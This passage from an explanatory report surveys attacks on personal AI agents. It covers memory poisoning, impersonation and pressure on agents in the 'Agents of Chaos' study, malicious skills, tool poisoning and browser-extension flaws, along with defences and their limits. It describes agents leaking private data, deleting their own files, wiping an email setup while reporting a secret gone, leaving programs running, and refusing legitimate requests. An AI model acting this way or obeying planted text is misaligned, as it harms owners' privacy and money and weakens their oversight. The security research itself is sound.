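Dash and colleagues tested the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes with their default prompts and memory settings. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. They assumed an attacker who could place text in something the agent would read, such as a web page, an email or a file, but could not access the memory directly, pose as the owner or find out which model was running. In each of 3,240 cases, they checked what the agent had saved and then made a related request in a new session.

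| What the outsider's text contained | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| An instruction that depends on a routine reply from the owner | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| One claim, repeated so that a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
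| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A harmful step that becomes part of a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 67% | 65% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two stages in each row and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes saves more readily and loads its stored memory at the start of every session, which helps it remember its owner's habits but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw consulted its memory only when the agent called a search tool.

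The results may not hold if an owner connects a stronger model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text directly, labelled as external data, instead of letting the agent fetch it. They tested only existing prompt-injection filters as defences, and measured the filters' false positives.

Torres and colleagues studied an email assistant. They adapted five memory systems from earlier research (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) and ran each on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the small Llama 3.1 8B. The attackers could send only emails and calendar invitations. Some were strangers with public information, and others were colleagues or contractors who knew the owner's projects.

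Each assistant first processed a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then faced 16 attack scenarios five times each. The assistants saved the planted material about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. The lowest rate for any pairing of memory system and model was 28%, for ExpeL with Llama. ExpeL stores past attempts as examples to learn from, and the models gave these less weight than stated facts.

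The 98% mainly reflects systems that save nearly everything they receive. OpenClaw's 34% shows that an agent can be much more selective by default. The planted entries also competed with only a week's worth of memories, and Yang and colleagues found that a fuller memory makes a large difference.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, which screens entries before the agent saves them and again when it retrieves them. Under its strictest rules, a model scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and how trustworthy its source is. A second model checks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. These rules cut the share of planted entries that were saved to an average of 15% with three of the models, but the share was 77% with Llama. When entries were also screened at retrieval, complete attacks succeeded less than 12% of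 the time on average with those three models and 20% of the time with Llama.

The defence made the assistant only slightly less useful in most combinations. In A-Mem, the assistant's answers were scored from 0 to 1 on how closely they matched the correct ones, and the score typically fell by 0.01 to 0.04. ExpeL lost more usefulness as the rules tightened, and Llama discarded many legitimate memories. The researchers wrote the usefulness test themselves, based on the same simulated week, and their attackers did not adapt to the defence.

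### Why prompt-injection filters catch only part of it

Filters can miss a false address or an invented office policy because neither needs to contain a command. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to find injections, was the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested. It caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items. It caught 84% of attacks with recognizable patterns, such as explicit instructions, but only 43% of those without. DataFilter caught 23% of all attacks and wrongly flagged 53% of harmless items, which would make it unusable for someone's mail.

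More training on this kind of attack helped little. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38% to 48%, while PromptArmor did slightly worse after the researchers adapted it.

Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap when they wrote each attack email in two styles, one that ordered a change and one that presented the same change as news or a polite request. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, detected 85% of the orders but only 6% of the other emails. DataFilter detected no emails in either style.

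A filter that examines one item at a time can also miss an attack split across several memory entries. *MemPoison* (2026), which tested ten agents, included attacks that worked only when the agent retrieved several individually plausible entries together. Without defences, planted memories shifted the agents' responses towards the attacker's aim in 55% to 67% of cases, although the same agents did well on ordinary tasks.

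### Defences built for memory

The most useful thing to record about a memory is its source, because a later check can then distinguish a stranger's claim from the owner's instruction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes such a proposal from the security company Forcepoint. The software would store each memory with its source, a risk score and a note of whether the owner had confirmed it. It would hold any new entry that contradicted an old one until the owner decided what to do. Bank details and security contacts would get extra scrutiny whatever their source.

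In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested how much source labels help and what drawbacks they have. Six recent models worked as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, with 150 planted items for each model. In one version, the model could see the labels and decide how to use them. In another, the software enforced the labels by preventing an entry from outside from starting an action, such as a payment, until the owner approved it. The table gives the attack success rates.

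| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough for four models, but an owner can't easily tell whether this is true of their agent's model, and an update may change it. Enforcement removes most of that uncertainty. The remaining 5% for Llama came from a simulated owner who approved one in ten bad requests. When that owner approved half of them, the rate rose to 15%.

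Enforcement interrupted the owner even when no attacker was present, because legitimate suppliers also send new bank details by email. With enforcement on, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the owner, down from between 89% and 100%. The software asked the owner about each genuine outside fact the first time an action depended on it, then treated the fact as the owner's own statement and did not ask again.

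Showing labels without enforcing them was more annoying for owners of the cautious models, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, which completed only 70% to 75% of requests without help. The software periodically merged entries on the same subject and gave the merged entry the lower level of trust. When it merged an owner's answer with an untrusted entry, the answer became untrusted and the model asked the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart fixed this.

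These results assume an owner who always knows the right answer. A real owner might check a supplier's new account number against the same fraudulent email. Motwani's planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defence.

An easier way to screen writes to memory is to tell the model not to save anything based only on a document. Pulipaka and colleagues refined such instructions until they blocked nearly all attacks on several models while still letting owners save things. But when the attacker tuned the text to get past the defence, the share of false memories that Kimi K2.6 saved rose from 6% to 65%. Unlike these instructions, a rule enforced by the software applies regardless of how the model interprets the document.

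Owners can also inspect what an agent has stored. Google gives Gemini users a page that lists their saved information. TechRadar recommends reading such pages occasionally but concedes that many people never will. Owners who do may miss a false entry that resembles an ordinary preference.

Deleting everything that came from a bad source is more thorough, if the software has recorded where each memory came from. In Motwani's test, when the software withdrew the attacker's documents, between 67% and 93% of the planted entries that each model had saved survived in memories without source records, while none survived in memories with them. Motwani did not measure how many genuine memories were also deleted. Automatic expiry also removes genuine facts that the owner may need later. None of these defences is aimed at users who shape an agent's memory to get harmful help, because those entries do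 come from the owner.

### How much of the evidence comes from real products

The oldest and most direct demonstrations on consumer products date from 2024. That year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that outside content could plant a lasting instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent an attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, including in new chats, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI fixed the app. According to Techzine, Google and other developers restricted changes to long-term memory after Rehberger showed in September 2024 that ChatGPT could store false facts about its user.

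Rehberger then paid for a month of Gemini and used a document to plant false facts in its memory, as Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes. A later study used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate threats to Gemini-powered assistants, including permanent memory poisoning, according to its abstract in Schneier on Security's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025).

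In a newer study, Pulipaka and colleagues tried attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Claude in 24 of 25 and Kimi in 22 of 25. These are not success rates for a typical attack, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their simulations. The trials also checked only whether the assistant saved the memory. Still, they show that the weakness existed in products people were using in spring 2026.

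The large studies are further from daily use. Torres and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Motwani all used simulated tasks, and none tested Muse or dots. TechRadar notes that an influential earlier attack, which reportedly succeeded more than 70% of the time, was tested under idealized conditions. The Gemini case was a researcher's experiment, although Dash and colleagues cite it as a real-world incident and the OECD lists it in a database of AI incidents and hazards as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Companies have tried to plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories, but none of these studies documents an owner who lost money or private data because of a poisoned memory.

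It is well established that outsiders can poison the memory of real products, but much less clear how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary owner. The best figures for default settings are for OpenClaw and Hermes, and range from 5% to 43% with the same model. These figures may also depend on the product's version. Dash and colleagues describe OpenClaw as searching its memory only when the agent chooses to, while Pulipaka and colleagues list it among the systems that put every memory into the context. If the second description fits an owner's installation, a planted entry would reach the agent without a search, and the 5% figure could be too low.

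## Strangers who message the agent: impersonation, pressure and sabotage

Early voice assistants obeyed any voice that used the right activation word, because they could not tell an owner from a stranger or a person from a loudspeaker. In June 2014, a Microsoft television commercial showed an actor giving an Xbox a spoken command, and viewers' consoles responded to it. In January 2017, a news anchor quoted a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa, which set off dollhouse orders on viewers' devices.

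Many more people can reach a personal agent if it has an email address. Outsiders can write to it directly instead of hiding text in a page or document, and if the agent objects, they can reply and try again. Before acting on a message, the agent has to work out who sent it and what that person is allowed to ask for. *Voice Agents* (2026) treats these as separate judgments, because recognizing a speaker doesn't establish whether that speaker may request a particular action. For example, Priya may ask the agent to move a dinner but not to send her the owner's bank statements, even if the agent is certain the request is from her.

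Agents are poorly equipped for both judgments. A displayed name doesn't prove identity, since many services let people change theirs to anything. The usual chat format also has only one role for users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several people write to the same agent, the software typically puts all their messages into that role and adds each name as ordinary text. Training adds to the problem, according to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), because developers have mostly built and tested agents to help whoever is in the conversation. When an agent phones a restaurant for its owner, as agents from Qwen and Honor already do, the person it talks to is not its owner.

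### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

*Agents of Chaos* is the fullest public record of strangers messaging personal agents. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Doug and Mira used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to a Discord server and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents could run any command on their machines, schedule tasks and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break them, mostly through ordinary conversation.

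Many requests succeeded without any disguise. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. They did most of what this person asked as long as it did not look harmful, even when it did not help the owner. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug refused but gave out the owner's private email address.

Ash disclosed more under pressure. A researcher whose email had gone missing rejected Ash's solutions, accused it of a privacy breach and said time was running out. Ash then handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine.

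To test whether Jarvis would protect private information, the team filled an invented owner's mailbox with emails containing a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent them unredacted.

In the impersonation case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash refused to cooperate in their existing channel because the account's permanent user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted its memory, settings and character files, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access, all at the impostor's request. The team suggests storing the owner's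 user ID in the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without such an ID.

After the two weeks ended, another researcher used the same trick to report an invented emergency, and Ash emailed its contacts a false accusation against a named person. A different non-owner gained more lasting influence by persuading Ash to help write rules for the Discord server and keep a link to them in its memory. This non-owner could still edit the rules, and later additions led Ash to remove people from the server and try to make other agents shut down. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

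### Sabotage

*Sabotage* means wasting, damaging or disabling the agent or its owner's data. The impersonation case fits this definition because Ash deleted its own files. The email disclosures don't, because the owners lost privacy but their agents and files still worked.

In the best-known example, an agent named Ash disabled its own email client. A researcher who was not Ash's owner told it a made-up password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After more pressure, it suggested resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation and wiped its local email setup, which its owner relied on and had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in the online mailbox.

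Researchers also made four attempts to trap agents in endless loops:

- Ash watched its files for changes, found that they had stopped changing after about three minutes, and ended the task properly.
- When the act of checking a file also altered it, Ash started two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the setup was complete.
- Flux took its own Discord messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
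- Ash and Flux, told to respond to each other's every message, kept talking and designed a protocol for coordinating agents.

In a corrected version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues write that the last conversation lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled tasks. The first version had reported that it continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Even that many tokens would be a modest waste. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, used a malicious tool server to make agents spend more than 60,000 tokens on a single task, and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. An owner who pays by the token could lose a significant amount of money that way. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, propose software that counts the tokens going in and out of every model call and limits the total.

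A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable by overloading it. One researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember every conversation, so each kept a growing file about this stranger on its owner's machine. The researcher then sent ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working. The crash was probably caused by the laboratory's mail setup, since 100 megabytes is not much for a commercial mailbox. But the agents failed to warn the owner about the storage they were using.

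Guilt was also an effective way to pressure an agent. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them rejected every remedy it offered as too small. Ash removed the names from its memory, then agreed to leave the server and refused to respond to other people, but it would not delete its entire memory file. More than an hour after Ash first agreed to leave, its owner told it that the server was its own, and it stayed. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made this possible, but they did not test that explanation.

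### The attacks that failed

The same agents resisted several attacks. Ash refused more than 14 variations of a request to spread a malicious message to other agents, including encoded text, instructions inside an image and fake administrator commands. It also refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher described this as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed the private emails, would not alter the bank account number in them.

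Doug and Mira both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was unsound because they asked the supposedly stolen Discord account to confirm that it was genuine. An owner who had really lost the account would have had no way to regain control. In another case, after noticing that a researcher had made the same request of both agents, Doug warned Mira, and the two agreed to be more careful.

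Many of the successful attacks resembled a colleague asking for help, while the failed ones were often easy to recognize. The two remaining cases did not involve hostile strangers. In one, Doug taught Mira to download research papers. In the other, Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects ended in an unexplained error from the model's provider.

### What the study can and cannot show

The study shows that these failures can happen in working agents with real email and chat accounts. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and a rate can't be calculated from their record because they did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded.

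The setup also made failures more likely. In the corrected version of the paper, the team acknowledges that it removed OpenClaw's default restrictions and did not follow its security recommendations. OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted operator, and newer wording extends this to a team whose members trust each other. Mutually hostile users are supposed to have separate installations. According to a summary by Shapira and colleagues, the agents also had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". Doug and Mira could reasonably have treated small favours for researchers as part of their job, though this mandate would hardly cover a stranger's request for someone's medical details.

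Unrestricted access explains much of the damage, but it does not fully explain why the agents obeyed. An agent that could only read and send email could not have deleted its own configuration or left programs running in the background. But Jarvis needed only to read mail and answer messages to disclose the private emails, and an email agent needs those abilities to be useful. The results also come from two models that their developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how current agents would behave.

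### How often impersonators succeed

Later studies turned such incidents into repeatable tests. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*. Among the models that completed the evaluation, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Eight scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results show that a message that fails against one model can succeed against another.

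*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 608 tasks based on real fraud cases. A model playing the attacker posed as a relative, colleague or official, and could back up its story with forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos. The agent worked in a simulated environment with 50 apps. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's recorded actions caused a financial loss or leaked sensitive information.

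| Model | Attack success rate, Chinese tasks | Attack success rate, English tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 10.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29.1% | 18.8% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.7% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 34.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 with added safety rules | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with added safety rules | 10.8% | 14.0% |

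In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed fewer than 4% of indirect prompt injections. That figure isn't directly comparable with the results of this test, because an impostor here could adapt over a long conversation, but a model that resists hidden commands may still be easy to deceive. In one task, the attacker posed as the owner's spouse and proposed a family trip. GPT-5.6 Sol paid after finding that the screenshot, brochure, website and booking app all agreed, but the attacker had made all four.

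This helps explain why checking did not protect the agents. In a comparison on 86 scenarios, forged material raised the average attack success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though the agents did more of the available checks. A check is only useful if its source is independent of the person making the request. Across the full test, attacks succeeded 16.3% of the time at the easiest level and 27.4% at the hardest, where accomplices confirmed the attacker's story. The hardest level also gave attackers more information about the owner, so accomplices don't account for the whole difference.

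Five explicit safety rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's losses sharply, apparently by making it more careful about acting. They did not make it better at spotting fakes. On the Chinese tasks, the share of deceptive material it failed to identify rose from 50% to 64%. For MiniMax-M3 on the English tasks, the rules cut the average loss per task from $124 to $96, but attacks succeeded slightly more often.

Cautious agents can also refuse legitimate requests. In a separate set of 84 legitimate tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused 32% of requests and MiniMax-M3 refused 51%, even though checks had confirmed that the requests were genuine. An owner whose agent refuses a third of legitimate requests may well switch to a less careful one.

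Yang, Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested 26 models as gatekeepers of confidential workplace information, such as a salary database. Some simulated users had permission to see the data, while others falsely claimed to have it or used role-play to get around the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping information from unauthorized users but only 60.4 for helping authorized ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1, but leaked more, with a privacy score of 91.1. GLM-5.3 did well on both, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness, so a model can protect confidential data and still help authorized users.

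GPT-5.6 Sol had a near-perfect privacy score despite its poor result against impostors. One likely reason is that the gatekeeping test had explicit rules about who could see what, whereas the fraud test required the model to judge whether a stranger's story was true. Even with explicit rules, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, which suggests that a stranger who keeps asking is more likely to get private information.

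### Verifying who sent a message

Software outside the model can check identity more reliably than the model can. In Kodathala's system, each user's device combines the user's secret key with the message, the time and a single-use number to produce a code, which a separate gateway checks. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code, and copying an old message doesn't work because the gateway rejects repeated numbers and, by default, messages more than five minutes old. Before the agent uses a tool, the gateway checks who sent the latest verified message and whether that person may take the action, regardless of the sender's display name or how urgent the request sounds.

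With the gateway in place, no attack in the eight scenarios succeeded against any of the 15 models, largely because the gateway is designed to block forbidden actions whatever the model does. A more informative comparison used the nine *Agents of Chaos* cases that Kodathala considered within the system's scope. The gateway blocked all nine, while a system that applied rules to actions without verifying identity blocked four. Kodathala both built and tested the gateway. In AgentDojo's simulated bank, the gateway also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient.

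Verifying identity does not stop an outsider's text from steering the agent while it works on a genuine request from the owner, because the agent is then acting with the owner's authority. Verification also requires people to enrol, which a family might do but a restaurant or a new client probably would not. An agent that deals with the public therefore needs a safe way to handle people it cannot verify.

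OpenClaw's *Security and access control* gives simpler advice for text messages. It recommends against giving an agent full autonomy over personal messages. It suggests accepting direct messages only from approved senders, using a separate number or account, and having the agent write drafts for the owner to approve. These measures would have prevented many of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*, but the owner would have to do more work.

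### People who share a home or a device

Family members, flatmates and guests may talk to the same speaker or use the same tablet as the owner, often with the owner's permission. *Homebot* (2026), on an AI agent for the home, notes that most home assistants assume one main user. Homebot can optionally recognize household members by voice and pass their identity to the agent. Its developers also planned to give each person a separate memory alongside one for the household, but had not yet built this.

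Without such separation, one person's instructions can affect another. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey of security risks in voice agents, warns that in shared homes and cars, a stored instruction may remain after the person who gave it has left and later influence what the agent does for someone else. It recommends recording who said what, keeping each user's memories apart and ensuring that memories can be deleted even after the software has merged or summarized them.

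Permission can also end, as when a flatmate moves out and should lose control of the front door. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) cites research in which agents kept using revoked permissions, and other work showing that an agent's memory can lose the revocation. Cryptographic codes can also fail at home. If the owner's device signs messages automatically, anyone who picks it up unlocked can send the agent a message with a valid code.

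## Malicious add-ons, browser extensions and connected tools

The maker of a malicious add-on starts from a better position than a stranger who has to talk an agent into helping, because the owner has chosen to install the add-on and wants the agent to use it.

### How an add-on reaches the model

A *skill* is a small package of files that teaches an agent a task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into metadata, written instructions, and supporting material such as scripts. The metadata describe what the skill does and when to use it, which helps the agent pick one that fits the owner's request. The instructions then guide the agent's work. If a skill includes scripts, they run on the owner's computer with the owner's full privileges (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*).

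A *tool server* is a program that offers tools to an agent, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. When the agent connects, the server sends a description of each tool, and the harness puts these descriptions into the model's context. A *browser extension* runs in the same browser as the agent and may be able to change the pages that the agent or its owner uses, without having to send the agent any text.

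Tool descriptions are meant to influence the model, so training it to ignore them would make the tools useless. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that a server's maker can use these descriptions to manipulate the agent, an attack it named tool poisoning. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) adds that the attack can work before the owner uses any of the server's tools, because the model has already read the descriptions. A check that starts with the first tool call is therefore too late to prevent such an attack.

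Add-ons can put their owners at risk in three ways. Some are malicious from the start, some change after the owner approves them, and some are legitimate but don't check who is giving a command.

### OpenClaw skills that spread password-stealing software

ClawHub is a marketplace where OpenClaw owners find skills. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then available and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

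The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarizers, Gmail connectors and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own software. Their documentation looked professional, but its first step was to install another program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and files from the desktop. The Windows version could record what the owner typed.

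Most of these attacks did not need to manipulate a model, because owners who followed the instructions installed the malware themselves. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 86% of them. A few attacks were more specific to agents. Koi found a skill that posed as a weather tool and sent out the file that stores OpenClaw's credentials, and *MalSkillBench* describes two skills that rewrote the agent's identity and goals.

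Criminals appear to have built ClawHavoc for profit, so it is stronger evidence of danger than a laboratory test. But Koi counted listings and did not report the number of installations or identify any victims, and the number of people who lost passwords or money is unknown.

Koi gave ClawHub a full list of the skills to remove. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for signed-in users to report a skill, and ClawHub hides any skill with more than three reports by default. OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*, an unofficial page, reports that ClawHub also added scanning by VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs. The marketplace kept growing, and by 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Some of the new malicious ones were disguised as security scanners.

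### The WhatsApp tool that changed after approval

*WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 7 April 2025) describes a test in which an agent was connected to two tool servers. One let the agent read and send the owner's WhatsApp messages. The other, run by the researchers playing the attacker, offered a random fact of the day. The owner approved this harmless tool. The second time the server started, it sent a different description of the tool, with instructions on how to use WhatsApp. The agent then redirected an ordinary outgoing message to the attacker's number and added the chat history it had already loaded.

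The attack worked without the agent calling the fact tool or the attacker's server contacting the WhatsApp one. Running the attacker's server in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access, would not have helped, because the attack worked entirely through text that the model read. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, since the agent could read the messages just as the owner could.

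The app asked the owner to confirm the message before sending it, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number instead of a contact's name, and the owner had to scroll sideways to see the stolen text. The owner approved a tool and then a message, and either approval step might have stopped the theft if the app had shown the tool's new description or the whole message. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it concludes that the attack made approval prompts irrelevant.

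This was a demonstration, and nobody lost messages. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, reported no fix. It noted that some apps showed owners a tool's description at first but did not tell them if the description later changed. SmarterArticles reports that OX Security disclosed a different flaw, in MCP itself, a year later, and that Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional.

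Two days after publishing the test, Invariant Labs added a version with no malicious server, in which a single WhatsApp message from a stranger made the agent leak the owner's contacts. The researchers found this attack slightly harder and had to adapt their text. They suggested that models may be trained to give a tool's results less authority than its description, but did not test this. If they are right, an add-on's maker has an advantage over someone who can only send the agent a message.

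### Claude for Chrome and the fake click

Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude act on websites where the owner is signed in. It accepts some commands from Anthropic's own site, claude.ai. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that it did not check which script on the page sent a command, so another extension could insert a script there and send Claude commands. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed. In May Anthropic restricted these commands to nine fixed tasks, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports that other extensions could still send them.

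Manifold Security then showed that another extension could still start any of the nine tasks by faking a click on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check. Three of the tasks read the owner's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google Doc with its comments. In the default mode, the owner had to approve the task before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10. If the owner had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately, and Manifold rated the severity at 9.6.

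Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged it the next day. Anthropic then closed the report because its ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and, in its words, "remains open pending a complete fix". It marked its internal report as resolved before 9 June. But when The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version in July, it found the weakness still there, with no patch as of 14 July. The site did not mention any victims. Manifold demonstrated the fake click but not the theft of any mail.

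To exploit the flaw in Claude for Chrome, an attacker would first need an extension in the owner's browser that can run scripts on claude.ai. This requirement makes an attack harder, but many ordinary extensions, including ad blockers, have permission to change web pages, and a bad update can make a legitimate extension malicious. Such an extension is already dangerous on the sites it can access. The flaw also put at risk accounts that the extension might have had no permission to access.

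Other companies made similar mistakes. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covers tests by Forever Security in which one extension took control of AI features in Chrome, Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Comet, it could read files on the computer and direct the agent. The attacks were all demonstrations, and the five products' makers paid the researchers about $20,000 in rewards. Google fixed Chrome in January and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. Smaller projects can have the same weakness. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a WhatsApp tool server used with Claude that accepted commands from any program running under the owner's account until version 0.2.1.

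An approval step does not protect the user if an attacker can approve the request. In November 2026 Forever Security published a test of Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to Claude's desktop app. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Dispatch also accepted commands from an ordinary session on claude.ai, and its approval requests appeared on a page that a malicious browser extension controlled. The extension approved the requests itself, and Claude installed a package that opened the computer's calculator. The researchers reported no real attacks. Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that being signed in to a website does not prove that the owner gave a particular command. Anthropic told the researchers that it planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but according to its help page in early November,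 existing users could still keep it.

### How many add-ons are malicious

Researchers have measured this mainly for skills, and their answers differ by a factor of about 200.

| Count | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share | How the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 12% | Audit of every skill, with a researcher validating each finding |
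| Koi, 16 February 2026 | over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | under 8% | Continued scanning as the marketplace grew |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 in two registries | 157 | 0.16% | Pattern search, test run in a sandbox, then manual review |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 134,934 in three marketplaces | 82 | 0.06% | Automated scan; includes only skills that hid a malicious purpose |
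| *Beyond Maliciousness* | about 6,260 in two marketplaces | 206 | 3.3% | Threat scores; another 132 skills were "suspicious" |

The 82 skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) exclude those that openly announced what they were. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) gives a combined figure of 5.4% for malicious and suspicious skills. Unit 42 cites a higher early estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed.

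Much of the variation between estimates comes from where and when researchers looked. ClawHub was under attack in February, and one campaign can upload hundreds of near-copies. Even in the much larger collection that Liu and colleagues studied, a single attacker was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub but counted republished copies separately. Its researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged.

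Estimates also depend on the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues required evidence of harmful behaviour, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so 0.16% is best read as a minimum for those registries. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that 26% of about 31,000 skills had at least one vulnerability, but that figure includes honest mistakes and does not measure the share of skills that are malicious.

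An owner's chance of installing something harmful depends partly on what kind of skill they want, so these percentages don't measure any one owner's risk. Koi's first count included 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, so someone looking for a wallet tracker was at greater risk than someone looking for a recipe finder. *Beyond Maliciousness* found that a skill's popularity was not a reliable sign that it was safe.

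### What the available checks would have caught

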